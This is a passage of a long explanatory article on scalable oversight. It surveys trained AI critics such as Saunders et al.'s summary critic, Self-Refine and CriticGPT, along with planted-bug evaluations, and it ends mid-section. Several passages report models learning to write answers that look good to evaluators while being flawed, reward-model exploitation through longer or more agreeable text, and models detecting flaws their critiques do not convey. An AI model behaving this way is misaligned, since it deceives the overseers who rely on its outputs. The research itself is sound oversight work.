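# Generating critiques of long-form model outputs without ground-truth rewards

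## What a critique is, and why scoring one is hard without an answer key

A critique is a text that points out specific problems in a given answer. Since 2022, researchers have trained language models to critique what other language models write. The model that writes the critique is called the critic, and the one that wrote the answer is the actor. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) set up the task in the form that most later work at OpenAI and elsewhere kept, in which the critic receives a question and an answer and describes a flaw in plain language. In one example, the question asks for the setting of a short story, the answer gives a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the answer omits that the kingdom is inside a video game. Anyone who reads the story can confirm this objection in a minute. With longer answers and more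 technical subjects, confirming an objection may take an expert an hour, and nobody may know whether the critic missed a worse flaw.

### Two critiques of one function

A short piece of code shows the difficulty. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reprints a task asking for a Python function that opens and returns a file but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. GPT-4's solution converts the requested path to a full path and checks that the result starts with `/safedir`. This check is unsafe because `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` starts with the same characters and passes. A symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) also passes if it is inside the directory but points outside it.

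Suppose two critics review this function. Critique A explains the flaw in the path check but also claims that the code will crash while computing the full path if the file does not exist. That claim is false, because that step only manipulates text, without accessing the disk. Critique B correctly notes that the function has no documentation string and that one comment repeats what the next line does, but neither point matters much.

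Which critique is better? McAleese and colleagues pose the same puzzle in general terms and answer it by asking human raters about several features separately. Four terms do most of the work:

- *Recall* is the share of the real problems that the critique finds.
- *Precision* is the share of the critique's claims that are real problems.
- A *hallucinated problem* is one that the critique reports and that does not exist, like the crash in critique A.
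- A *nitpick* is a comment that is true but too minor to be worth the reader's time, like both comments in critique B.

Suppose an expert lists four problems worth fixing: the path check, the symbolic links, and two places where the function swallows an error and returns nothing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual formulas. Precision is the number of claims that match the expert's list divided by the number of claims made. Recall is the number of matches divided by the length of the list. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is set to zero if both are zero. Suppose a second, stricter expert then adds critique B's two small points, bringing the list to six problems.

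| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique A, list of four | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.33 |
| Critique B, list of four | 0/2 | 0/4 | 0 |
| Critique A, list of six | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| Critique B, list of six | 2/2 | 2/6 | 0.50 |

The ranking flips, although neither critique changed and the two experts agree on every fact. They differ only on whether a nitpick counts as a problem. So a precision figure means little until one knows what its makers counted as a problem. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates grading criteria, defines this explicitly for open-ended questions. It counts missing facts, missing caveats and shallow reasoning as quality issues, but not tone, formatting, suggestions outside the scope of the question or pure preferences.

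Researchers in programming education arrived at a similar scheme. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a study in which Koutcheme and colleagues graded feedback to students on completeness (it identifies all the issues), perceptivity (it identifies at least one) and selectivity (it invents none). By those criteria, critique A is perceptive but neither complete nor selective, and critique B is only selective.

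Real critiques tend to mix the two types. CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained, caught the unsafe path check in this function. It also flagged the code for opening files only for reading, and its developers note that it overstated how serious such issues were. They found that, in general, critiques that make more claims are more likely to include the important bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented problem.

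### What critiques are for

Critiques help a person evaluate an answer or help a model revise it. In revision, the actor reads the critique and writes a new version, as when the model in the story example adds that the kingdom belongs to the game Minecraft.

The first use matters because people's judgments guide the training of language models. If an evaluator does not check answers carefully, Saunders and colleagues argue, the model may learn to write answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed. Careful checking becomes scarcer as models take on work that few people can check. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving models useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate directly. Critics are one proposed remedy, because verifying a bug that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it. For example, a reader who has never heard of the path trick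 can confirm the bug by trying `/safedir_old`.

The asymmetry makes the claims inside a critique easier to check. But an evaluator also needs to know whether the critic missed anything, which requires searching the whole answer again.

Nor does assistance always help the person who gets it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had raters judge whether sentences from an AI's answers were accurate, and showed some of them output from an AI fact-checker. On 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence, raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided raters when its verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts did better still when the verdict was right, reaching as much as 86%, but they relied on it too much and did worse than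 unaided raters when it was wrong. When the team repeated the test with more practised raters, the evidence alone no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

These experiments tested a fact-checking assistant on single sentences, so they do not establish how critiques of long answers affect people. But a critique is more like the fuller display than a list of search results, because it is an argument for a conclusion. A hallucinated problem in a confident critique could therefore do more harm than wasting the reader's time.

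In the second use, a model reads the critique and needs more information than a score contains. A grade of 6 out of 10 is enough to rank one essay below another, but *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the actor cannot learn from the grade which paragraph failed or what edit would repair it.

### With and without an answer key

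For some tasks, a program can score the answer, and that score is a ground-truth reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that has to add up all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final number and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 if not. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs whose correct outputs are known. A Fibonacci function passes if it returns 55 for the tenth number and the right values for the other test cases. Ground-truth rewards let a developer train a model on thousands of problems without human ratings, and this type of training produced the large gains in mathematics and programming that began in late 2024.

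Lambert's contrasting example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A good answer must be clear, accurate, complete and helpful, but there is no single correct answer to compare it with. The same is true of essays, research reports and most replies from an ordinary assistant. Kim and colleagues note that one response may be fluent but incomplete, while another is creative but doesn't follow its instructions.

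Much real code also lacks an answer key, even though code can be tested. The unsafe solution to the `/safedir` problem would pass a test suite that tries one file inside the directory and one in `/etc`. To write a test that it fails, somebody has to think of `/safedir_old`, and finding that case is the critic's job.

Some critiques can be checked against an answer key. Saunders and colleagues built small artificial tasks that allow this, such as adding two six-digit numbers, where the critic must name a wrong digit and supply the right one. The hundred-thousands digit of 505,579 + 900,050 is 4, and a few lines of code can confirm a critique that changes a wrong digit there to 4. No such program exists for a critique of an essay, and three separate things remain unknown: whether each claim in the critique is true, whether the critique missed anything important, and whether it helps whoever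 receives it.

Checking whether a claim is true takes expertise and time. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. These contractors spent about fifty minutes writing each critique, and still sometimes lacked the knowledge of a particular library that the task required. When contractors compared two critiques for overall quality, they often disagreed. They agreed more when the researchers gave them a description of a known bug to look for.

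Researchers also plant flaws in answers and count how many the critic finds, to measure what a critique missed. This measures recall on the planted flaws but not precision. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests automated reviewers on research papers with inserted errors, explains that an objection to an unaltered passage may be a hallucination or may point to a real mistake in the original paper, and only an expert can tell which.

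A critique can be true and thorough and still fail to help. On writing tasks, Kim and colleagues first replaced a small critic with a larger one, keeping the draft and the revising model fixed. A language model that graded the critiques on their own scored the larger critic higher, but the revisions improved hardly more on average. When they instead replaced the revising model with a larger one, keeping the draft and critique fixed, the revisions improved substantially more. Some of a critique's value thus depends on the model that uses it and can't be measured by examining the critique alone. Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to reward critics for what their critiques lead to.

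### Sampling, search and learned scores

The methods for building critics draw on a handful of standard techniques, which apply to any text a language model writes.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then samples one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where the length of each piece is the probability of its token. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before sampling. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperatures near zero, the model nearly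 always picks the most likely token.

Because sampling is random, the same critic can review the same answer twice and mention the path check in only one of its critiques. Plain sampling means drawing one or more critiques this way, independently.

Beam search looks for the most probable text instead of sampling tokens at random. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, say two, extends each by every possible token, and retains the two most probable results. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it compares 100,000 candidates at each step. The method suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. Aboulalaâ explains that it does badly in open-ended writing because the most probable text is also the most predictable, and tends to be short, bland or repetitive. Force Sampling Beam Search, which OpenAI developed for its code critics, also keeps the best few partial texts, but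 ranks them by a learned score instead of probability.

That learned score comes from a reward model, a model trained on human ratings to predict how good people would find a text. Usually, people compare pairs of texts and choose the one they prefer. The reward model gives each text a number r, and training adjusts these numbers so that the predicted chance of a person preferring text A to text B, 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), fits the recorded choices. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. If one critique scores higher than another, people would probably prefer it, but its claims may still be false. If the raters could not check an obscure claim, the reward model cannot learn from their choices whether such claims deserve credit.

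Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Lambert describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then let the language model generate texts and adjust it so that texts with high rewards become more likely. A critic can be trained the same way, with critiques in place of answers. The risk is that the model learns to write texts that score well without being good. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) names two familiar results, longer answers and more agreeable ones. A critic trained this way might learn to write long lists of plausible complaints.

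Best-of-N draws N independent samples from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If a single critique has a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw, then at least one of eight independent critiques will catch it about 94% of the time. Best-of-N returns such a critique only if the reward model scores it above the rest, which may sound just as confident.

A cheaper scorer is a judge, a language model prompted with criteria to grade or compare texts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. It also notes that the order of two answers can change the verdict and that judges favour text they wrote themselves. The agreement figure also overstates how well judges perform, because two raters who choose between two options by coin toss agree half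 the time. Agreement of 80% is therefore only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement exceeded the chance-corrected figure by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Judges that gave the same verdict each time often had a severe bias towards the answer in one position.

Even so, a flawed judge can be good enough for some training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a model on creative writing without an answer key, human labels or a stronger teacher, by comparing the model's outputs with each other under a changing set of criteria. Human readers preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. Models trained with competing methods stopped improving within a few hundred steps, while this one kept improving past a thousand.

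## 2022 to 2023: the first trained critics, for summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained their critic on summaries, which are far easier to check than the code and research papers that later critics reviewed. This let them test whether critiques help people find real flaws and whether they help a model revise.

### One model for six tasks

The base task was topic-based summarization. The model reads a passage and writes up to a paragraph answering a question about one aspect of it, such as what happened to a character in the winter of 1990. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and answers about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They usually included a question that the passage does not address, for which the correct answer is blank.

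The team gathered its training data in rounds. It first trained a model on the contractors' summaries. Contractors then criticized the summaries that this model wrote and revised them to fix each criticism. The team trained a new model on this material as well, and contractors judged whether its critiques were helpful. The final model performed six tasks:

| Task | The model receives | The model writes |
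|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | An answer |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain flaws? |
| Critique | Question, answer | A flaw in the answer |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
| Critique-guided revision | Question, answer, critique | A new answer that addresses the critique |
| Direct revision | Question, answer | A better answer |

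The model learned by imitating people, without reinforcement learning. Its training data included about 15,000 critiques of topic-based summaries and 42,000 judgments of helpfulness. One model was trained for everything, as both actor and critic, so that the critic would have access to anything the actor had learned that bears on a mistake.

For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers could have sampled a word. Instead they often read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers, and computed:

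Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.75. The same calculation gives a critique's helpfulness score and an answer's critiqueability score. A high critiqueability score means the answer probably has flaws. Both scores predict what a contractor would say, so they can reproduce contractors' mistakes, as a reward model can.

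The critic writes an objection even to a flawless summary, because its prompt already contains a "Yes" to the question of whether there are any critiques. The critiqueability score compensates by helping decide whether to request a critique, and the helpfulness score does so by helping discard bad ones.

In one published sample, the helpfulness score ranked correct critiques above incorrect ones, but all of them were about a spelling mistake. A summary of an article on human rights contained the phrase "foremost principals", where the writer meant "principles". The researchers drew eight critiques and removed the duplicates, which left five. The three that gave the right correction scored between 0.58 and 0.73, while the two that proposed adding a letter to "principals" scored 0.13 and 0.15. A contractor agreed with the score in all five cases. Saunders and colleagues suspected, however,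 that their score favoured nitpicks over severe flaws.

The sample also shows how repetitive plain sampling can be. In another example, about a woman's family, four of the eight critiques were slightly reworded requests for her children's names. The team had tried training the model to write a list of critiques at once, which might have reduced the repetition, but returned to single critiques to keep the project simple.

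### Helping people find flaws

In the main experiment, contractors read a question and a summary and wrote as many critiques as they could. The summaries came from the model, a contractor doing the task honestly, and the same contractor trying to mislead the reader with a flaw that was hard to detect. For each summary, one contractor worked alone and another had help from the critic.

The helper sampled eight critiques, one each at temperatures 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The software then removed duplicates, sorted the remaining critiques by helpfulness score, and displayed them with their scores. Contractors could click to adopt a critique and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

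Contractors who were given suggested critiques found about 50% more problems than those working alone. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54%, and rated these summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6. Most of the additional critiques were minor, but the number of major and critical ones rose too. In an earlier trial, contractors found 0.74 critiques per summary when working alone, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes in each case.

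These numbers would look the same if people were accepting bad suggestions. A contractor who adopts a false objection to a good summary also adds a critique to the count and lowers the rating. Asking a second contractor to arbitrate does not solve the problem, because a plausible false objection may persuade that person too.

The misleading summaries allowed a check that did not depend on the critic or on anyone's reaction to its suggestions, because their writers had recorded the intended flaw. If help had only made contractors more credulous, they would have written more critiques without finding that flaw more often. They found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is roughly two and a half standard errors. The writers also judged the other critiques of their misleading summaries, and considered 71% of those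 written with help valid, compared with 73% of those written without.

One published case concerns the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. The honest summary mentioned preventing offences by "the police service and ministry staff", and the misleading version replaced the police service with judges. The unassisted contractor noted two omissions but missed the switch. The critic generated the objection that the ministry is not responsible for preventing offences by "the judges and ministry staff", and the assisted contractor copied it word for word. This critique catches the planted flaw, but it also wrongly rejects the part about ministry staff, which the honest summary included.

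Contractors with help wrote 0.96 valid critiques per summary, against 0.62 without. Combined with the nearly equal percentages of valid critiques, these figures imply that contractors with help also wrote more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary against 0.23. Even with help, contractors missed more than half of the intended flaws.

The conditions also favoured the critic, because the team chose longer passages to obtain a larger effect and told contractors to read only as much of the text as they needed. However, people could do this task fairly well alone, which left less for a critic to add. Saunders and colleagues presented the result as a proof of concept and did not claim the effect would carry over to material that people find truly hard.

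### Revising with and without a critique

Direct revision, in which the actor revises the same answer without seeing a critique, is the baseline for testing whether a critique helps the actor revise. Comparing the critique-guided revision only with the original answer is not enough, because the actor may improve its answer when it is simply told to.

Saunders and colleagues let the model keep its original answer if the critiqueability score favoured it, since a perfect answer can only get worse. For large models, revisions made with and without critiques both clearly beat the original. Small models gained little or nothing, and did especially badly when they used critiques and had to accept the revision.

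Critique-guided revision appeared to beat direct revision only when the researchers sampled N critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score (best-of-N), not when they used a single random critique. Larger values of N seemed to help further, although the results were noisy.

But sampling eight critiques takes extra computation, which could be used in other ways. The model could write eight new answers and keep the one with the lowest critiqueability score. Critique-guided revision was competitive with this method. The model could also write eight direct revisions of the same answer, without a critique, and choose among them by the same score. This did at least as well as critique-guided revision and possibly better. So much of the improvement may have come from generating several texts and choosing among them, with the content of the critique adding little. The question is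 still open, and researchers in 2026 still run controls in which the actor receives no critique or a shuffled one.

Unlike a direct revision, a critique gives reasons that a person can read and check. This comparison leaves out that advantage.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A model may give an answer a high critiqueability score, correctly predicting that people would find fault with it, and then write a critique that misses the fault. An evaluator who relied on the critique would approve the answer, even though the model had information that should have led to its rejection.

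Saunders and colleagues designed the generator-discriminator-critique gap to measure how often this happens. It compares three abilities of a model: writing answers (the generator), telling good answers from bad ones (the discriminator), and describing flaws (the critic). To put them on one scale, the researchers used each to choose between two answers that the model had written to the same question:

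- The generator makes no choice, which amounts to taking one of the two at random.
- The discriminator picks the answer with the lower critiqueability score.
- The critic writes one critique of each answer. A person rates how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the less serious problem wins.

People then compare the chosen answer with an ordinary sample from the generator. A random choice wins 50% of the time and a perfect choice wins 75%, because half the comparisons are with the same answer, which counts as half a win, and the perfect choice wins the rest.

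If the discriminator beats the critic, the model can detect flaws that its critiques do not convey. On summaries, the discriminator beat the critic by about the same margin for models of every size, so there was no sign that larger models would close the gap. When people saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, the critic did better but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. On the artificial tasks with answer keys, the discriminator was ahead on logic puzzles, while the critic was ahead on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

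The gap is an imperfect measure of withheld objections. A discriminator can succeed without detecting any flaw. For example, Saunders and colleagues point out that it might recognize the style of a contractor whose summaries are often poor. The critic also has an unfair advantage. Because a person checks each critique, the critic can get credit for correct objections even when the model has little confidence in them.

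In a related test without the person, the researchers paired honest summaries with misleading ones and tried to identify the honest one from scores alone. The critiqueability score did this better than the helpfulness score of the best critique. Sampling more critiques made the helpfulness score more accurate, but its accuracy levelled off below that of the critiqueability score. A high-scoring critique is therefore weak evidence that an answer is bad, as one would expect if a critique pointing out a misspelled word can score 0.73.

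In 2024, McAleese and colleagues studied the gap again while working on CriticGPT, which they trained on code with planted bugs. They built discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with the code, and added good and bad code from many other sources to make the discriminators as accurate as possible. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Discriminator scores were generally a poor guide to how well critics would do.

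The team tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract what a model has learned about flaws, and left the gap to future work. This weakens the original reading of the gap, which treated the discriminator's performance as a measure of everything the model could detect. If critics succeed on half of the discriminator's worst failures, that performance is not an upper limit. But the test covered only the discriminator's failures, so it did not measure how many bugs the discriminator detected and the critics missed. The tasks also differed, since a critique catches a bug if any of its comments describes it, while a discriminator must give a single probability for the whole program.

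### Critics made by prompting alone

Saunders and colleagues needed tens of thousands of human judgments to build their critic. Soon after, general-purpose models became good enough to write critiques on request, and researchers began building loops in which one model writes an answer, critiques it and revises it.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes Anthropic's method for training a harmless assistant with AI feedback, includes an early test of having a model critique its own response and then rewrite it. Anthropic's researchers compared this with asking for the revision directly. Critiques led to revisions that scored better on harmlessness for small models, but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers read critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model and found many inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original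 responses. They kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known loop of feedback and revision. With no additional training, the same model writes a draft, is prompted for feedback on it, and then revises the draft using that feedback. This repeats for up to four rounds, and each revision prompt contains all earlier drafts and feedback. Examples in the prompts show the model how to name a specific passage and propose a specific change. In one case, the draft code adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the feedback recommends the formula n(n + 1)/2, and the revision uses it.

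The gains depended heavily on the task. For replies in a dialogue, a GPT-4 judge preferred GPT-4's revised version 74.6% of the time and the first draft 25.4%. On school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics was that everything looked good. When an external source indicated whether the model's answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 percentage points.

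Madaan and colleagues also ran the loop without feedback, so the model just revised its output over several rounds. Removing feedback lowered the share of programs the model improved in code optimization only from 27.5% to 24.8%, but it lowered the score for rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment from 43.2 to 0. They also examined 35 failures in code and mathematics and traced nearly all of them to the feedback, which gave the wrong location for the error in 33% of cases and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the model misapplied good feedback.

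Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected that many reported gains came from outside information. Several earlier studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. A loop of that kind never spoils a correct answer, and on a multiple-choice question it can succeed by trying the remaining options. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction with and without this information, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA):

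| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Corrected, using the answer key to stop | Corrected, without the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Without the answer key, every accuracy figure fell. On mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

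Huang and colleagues also re-examined a task on which Self-Refine had succeeded, writing text that uses 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt did not clearly state that every word had to appear, but the feedback step asked for missing words. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words, and self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%. On this task, the feedback had mostly supplied an instruction that the original prompt lacked.

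Compute was another problem. In a variant where copies of a model debate by critiquing one another's answers, nine responses yielded 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers yielded 88.2%. The same concern about compute had come up with best-of-8 direct revisions. But majority voting needs short answers that can match, so it doesn't work for essays.

Problems with exact solutions show what goes wrong inside such a loop. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, had GPT-4 colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. Its success rate was 16% on the first attempt and 2% after it critiqued and revised its own answers. As a checker, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its critiques often cited connections that did not exist. With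 a program as the checker, the success rate was 38% when GPT-4 learned only that its answer was wrong and 34% when it received a list of every error. It was 40% when GPT-4 simply generated up to 15 fresh answers until the program accepted one. On a block-stacking task, more detailed feedback did help, raising the success rate from 60% with a bare rejection to 87% when the program named the first error.

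These results concern problems with definite answers. Huang and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning, and noted that a model may judge style or safety better than it judges its own logic. This fits the results in Self-Refine, where the largest gains came on tasks that involved tone and preference. Long reports fall between these two kinds of task because they contain factual claims and arguments as well as style.

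Later work has narrowed the objection without removing it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without outside feedback and found gains on most tasks. The gains were largest on logic puzzles with easily checked solutions, where a second attempt removed about 66% of the errors on average. On those puzzles, the models wrote a revised answer without a separate critique. They did write critiques on harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, but the gains were smaller, and in the worst case revision made correct answers wrong on 13% of the questions. The study did not cover long-form writing.

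A written critique still seems to help weaker models most, as it did in Constitutional AI. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a critique step raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and a larger model made smaller gains on several other sets. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, identifies feedback quality as the main bottleneck. Self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer, and self-critique cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

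*RefineBench* (2025) comes closer to open-ended work, grading answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields against checklists. Most models gained little from revising their own answers over five rounds, and reasoning models tended to keep fixing the aspects they had addressed at first. Most models improved their answers substantially when told what was missing.

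## 2024: critics trained on bugs that people planted in code

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate human critiques of summaries, which people could check fairly well on their own. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used RLHF to train CriticGPT to critique code written by ChatGPT. Experienced programmers often overlooked bugs in this code. The team wanted a method for long-form and open-ended tasks with no ground-truth reward, so they trained the critic on human ratings rather than test results.

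OpenAI's researchers chose code partly because people can more easily determine whether a reported bug is real than whether a conversational reply is good. Buggy code from AI assistants was also a practical problem, and OpenAI planned to build a model to do AI alignment research, which would involve a lot of programming.

The questions and answers came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The team kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and extracted the largest block of code from each. CriticGPT quotes passages from this code and comments on each one. A quoted passage with its comment is called a highlight.

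### How contractors planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to put bugs into ChatGPT's code, a procedure they called tampering. It had five steps:

1. The contractor receives a question and ChatGPT's code. In one example, a function returns n empty lists, which it creates with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`.
2. The contractor edits the code to introduce a subtle bug. Here the new version is `[[]] * n`. The output still looks like n empty lists, but it is a single list repeated n times, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.
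3. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
4. The contractor checks the bug against a critic, which has to miss it in at least one of three sampled critiques. If the critic catches it every time, the contractor tries a trickier bug.
5. The contractor rates and ranks four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models, and the fourth is the contractor's own description from step 3, which the team called the gold critique.

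The test in step 4 is fairly lenient. A critic that catches a bug 70% of the time still has about a 66% chance of missing it at least once in three attempts. The team also did not enforce the rule strictly. The rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler, and the researchers had more trouble finding them. The team upgraded the contractors' critic twice during the project, so many bugs had to get past ChatGPT and many others had to get past an early CriticGPT.

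The total and average lengths in the paper's appendix imply about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, although the main text describes the large majority of the training data as tampered. On tampered code, the models' critiques averaged 310 tokens, while the contractors' gold critiques averaged 126. Contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, but they occasionally ranked a model's critique above their own.

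### Why the team did not rely on ordinary answers

It would have been simpler to collect ratings for critiques of ChatGPT's unmodified answers. McAleese and colleagues gave four reasons for not relying on this:

- Raters' preferences depend partly on style, so they may overstate how good a critic is.
- Raters may be unable to check a critique's more obscure claims.
- Raters may fail to notice an important problem that the critique misses.
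- Many answers have no severe flaws, so critiques of them teach the critic little.

A planted bug guarantees that there is something to find, and the rater knows what it is. Planting bugs therefore deals well with the last problem and, for the planted bug only, with the third. It helps much less with the second, because if a critique also claims that the code mishandles some unusual input, the rater has to investigate that claim without help, as with an ordinary answer.

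Later evidence suggests that this is hard even for experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) assembled arguments about whether a program was correct. Some reached the right verdict but misidentified the program's errors, like a critique that rejects buggy code for a bad reason. Human experts correctly explained what was wrong with such an argument 26% of the time, and the best model did so 40% of the time. Ambiguity may partly explain the experts' low score, because the test compared each explanation with only one other expert's.

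McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any tampered code. GPT-4, used in place of human raters, judged these critics far worse on both planted and natural bugs, and the team did not follow up with a human evaluation. The team suspected that the raters who supplied the training data had disagreed too much for the reward model to learn from their ratings.

### The rating form

Contractors saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who had written them, and answered six questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7:

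| Question | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed some | Mentioned all |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

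The researchers called the first measure critique-bug inclusion and the second comprehensiveness. On each of the first five questions, a score of 4 meant the rater was unsure. Contractors also wrote a rationale for their ratings, and more experienced colleagues reviewed a sample of the work.

The questions about nitpicks and fake problems ask only whether a critique contains any, which penalizes long critiques. If each comment had a 10% chance of describing a fake problem, whoever wrote it, 10% of critiques with one comment would contain a fake problem, compared with 41% of critiques with five. People wrote fewer comments than the models, which may explain part of their advantage on the question about fake problems.

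The team used the scores only to compare critiques within a set of four, because raters are more consistent within a set than across sets. If critique A scores 1 for comprehensiveness and critique B scores 2, B wins that comparison, and a tie counts as half a win for each. From all these results the researchers calculated Elo scores, the system that chess uses to rank players. If two critics have Elo scores R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a contractor prefers A's critique is:

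1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. The same curve relates a reward model's scores to preferences, with one point of reward corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

### How much raters agreed

McAleese and colleagues measured contractors' agreement on each question with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The contractors agreed much more about whether a critique caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a problem.

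The researchers then measured how often two contractors who had assessed the same pair of critiques preferred the same one overall. Agreement was low on code written in response to ChatGPT users' requests that raters had scored poorly, which came with no bug description. It was considerably higher on tampered code that came with a description. This supports the case for tampering, but the two sets also contained different code. Planted bugs were more severe on average, which might itself make agreement easier.

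### Training the reward model and the critic

The reward model learned to predict contractors' overall rankings. Its training data included all the comparisons of critiques and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as the computing budget allowed. Critique-bug inclusion influenced training only through these rankings, because contractors who knew about the bug tended to give higher rankings to critiques that caught it.

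The team then trained the critic against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using only prompts that asked for critiques. The critic and the reward model both started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT, and training the critic took less compute than training ChatGPT. The full system adds Force Sampling Beam Search, which is used in the comparisons with human critics below unless stated otherwise.

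### Results on planted and natural bugs

The researchers tested CriticGPT on two sets of code. One contained planted bugs that they had kept out of training, and the other contained natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating work. For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote critiques by hand. They could run the code and consult manuals, and nobody rated their own critiques.

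On planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than people did, and so did ChatGPT, the baseline, which was prompted to write critiques but not trained as a critic. Step 4 of tampering tended to remove bugs that a critic model always caught and applied no such filter for people, so the selection of bugs did not favour the models. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poor results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also thought some people could surely outperform the models.

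The natural bugs were a better test of ordinary use, and one that favoured people, because a person had already found each bug once. Raters' overall preferences were closer here:

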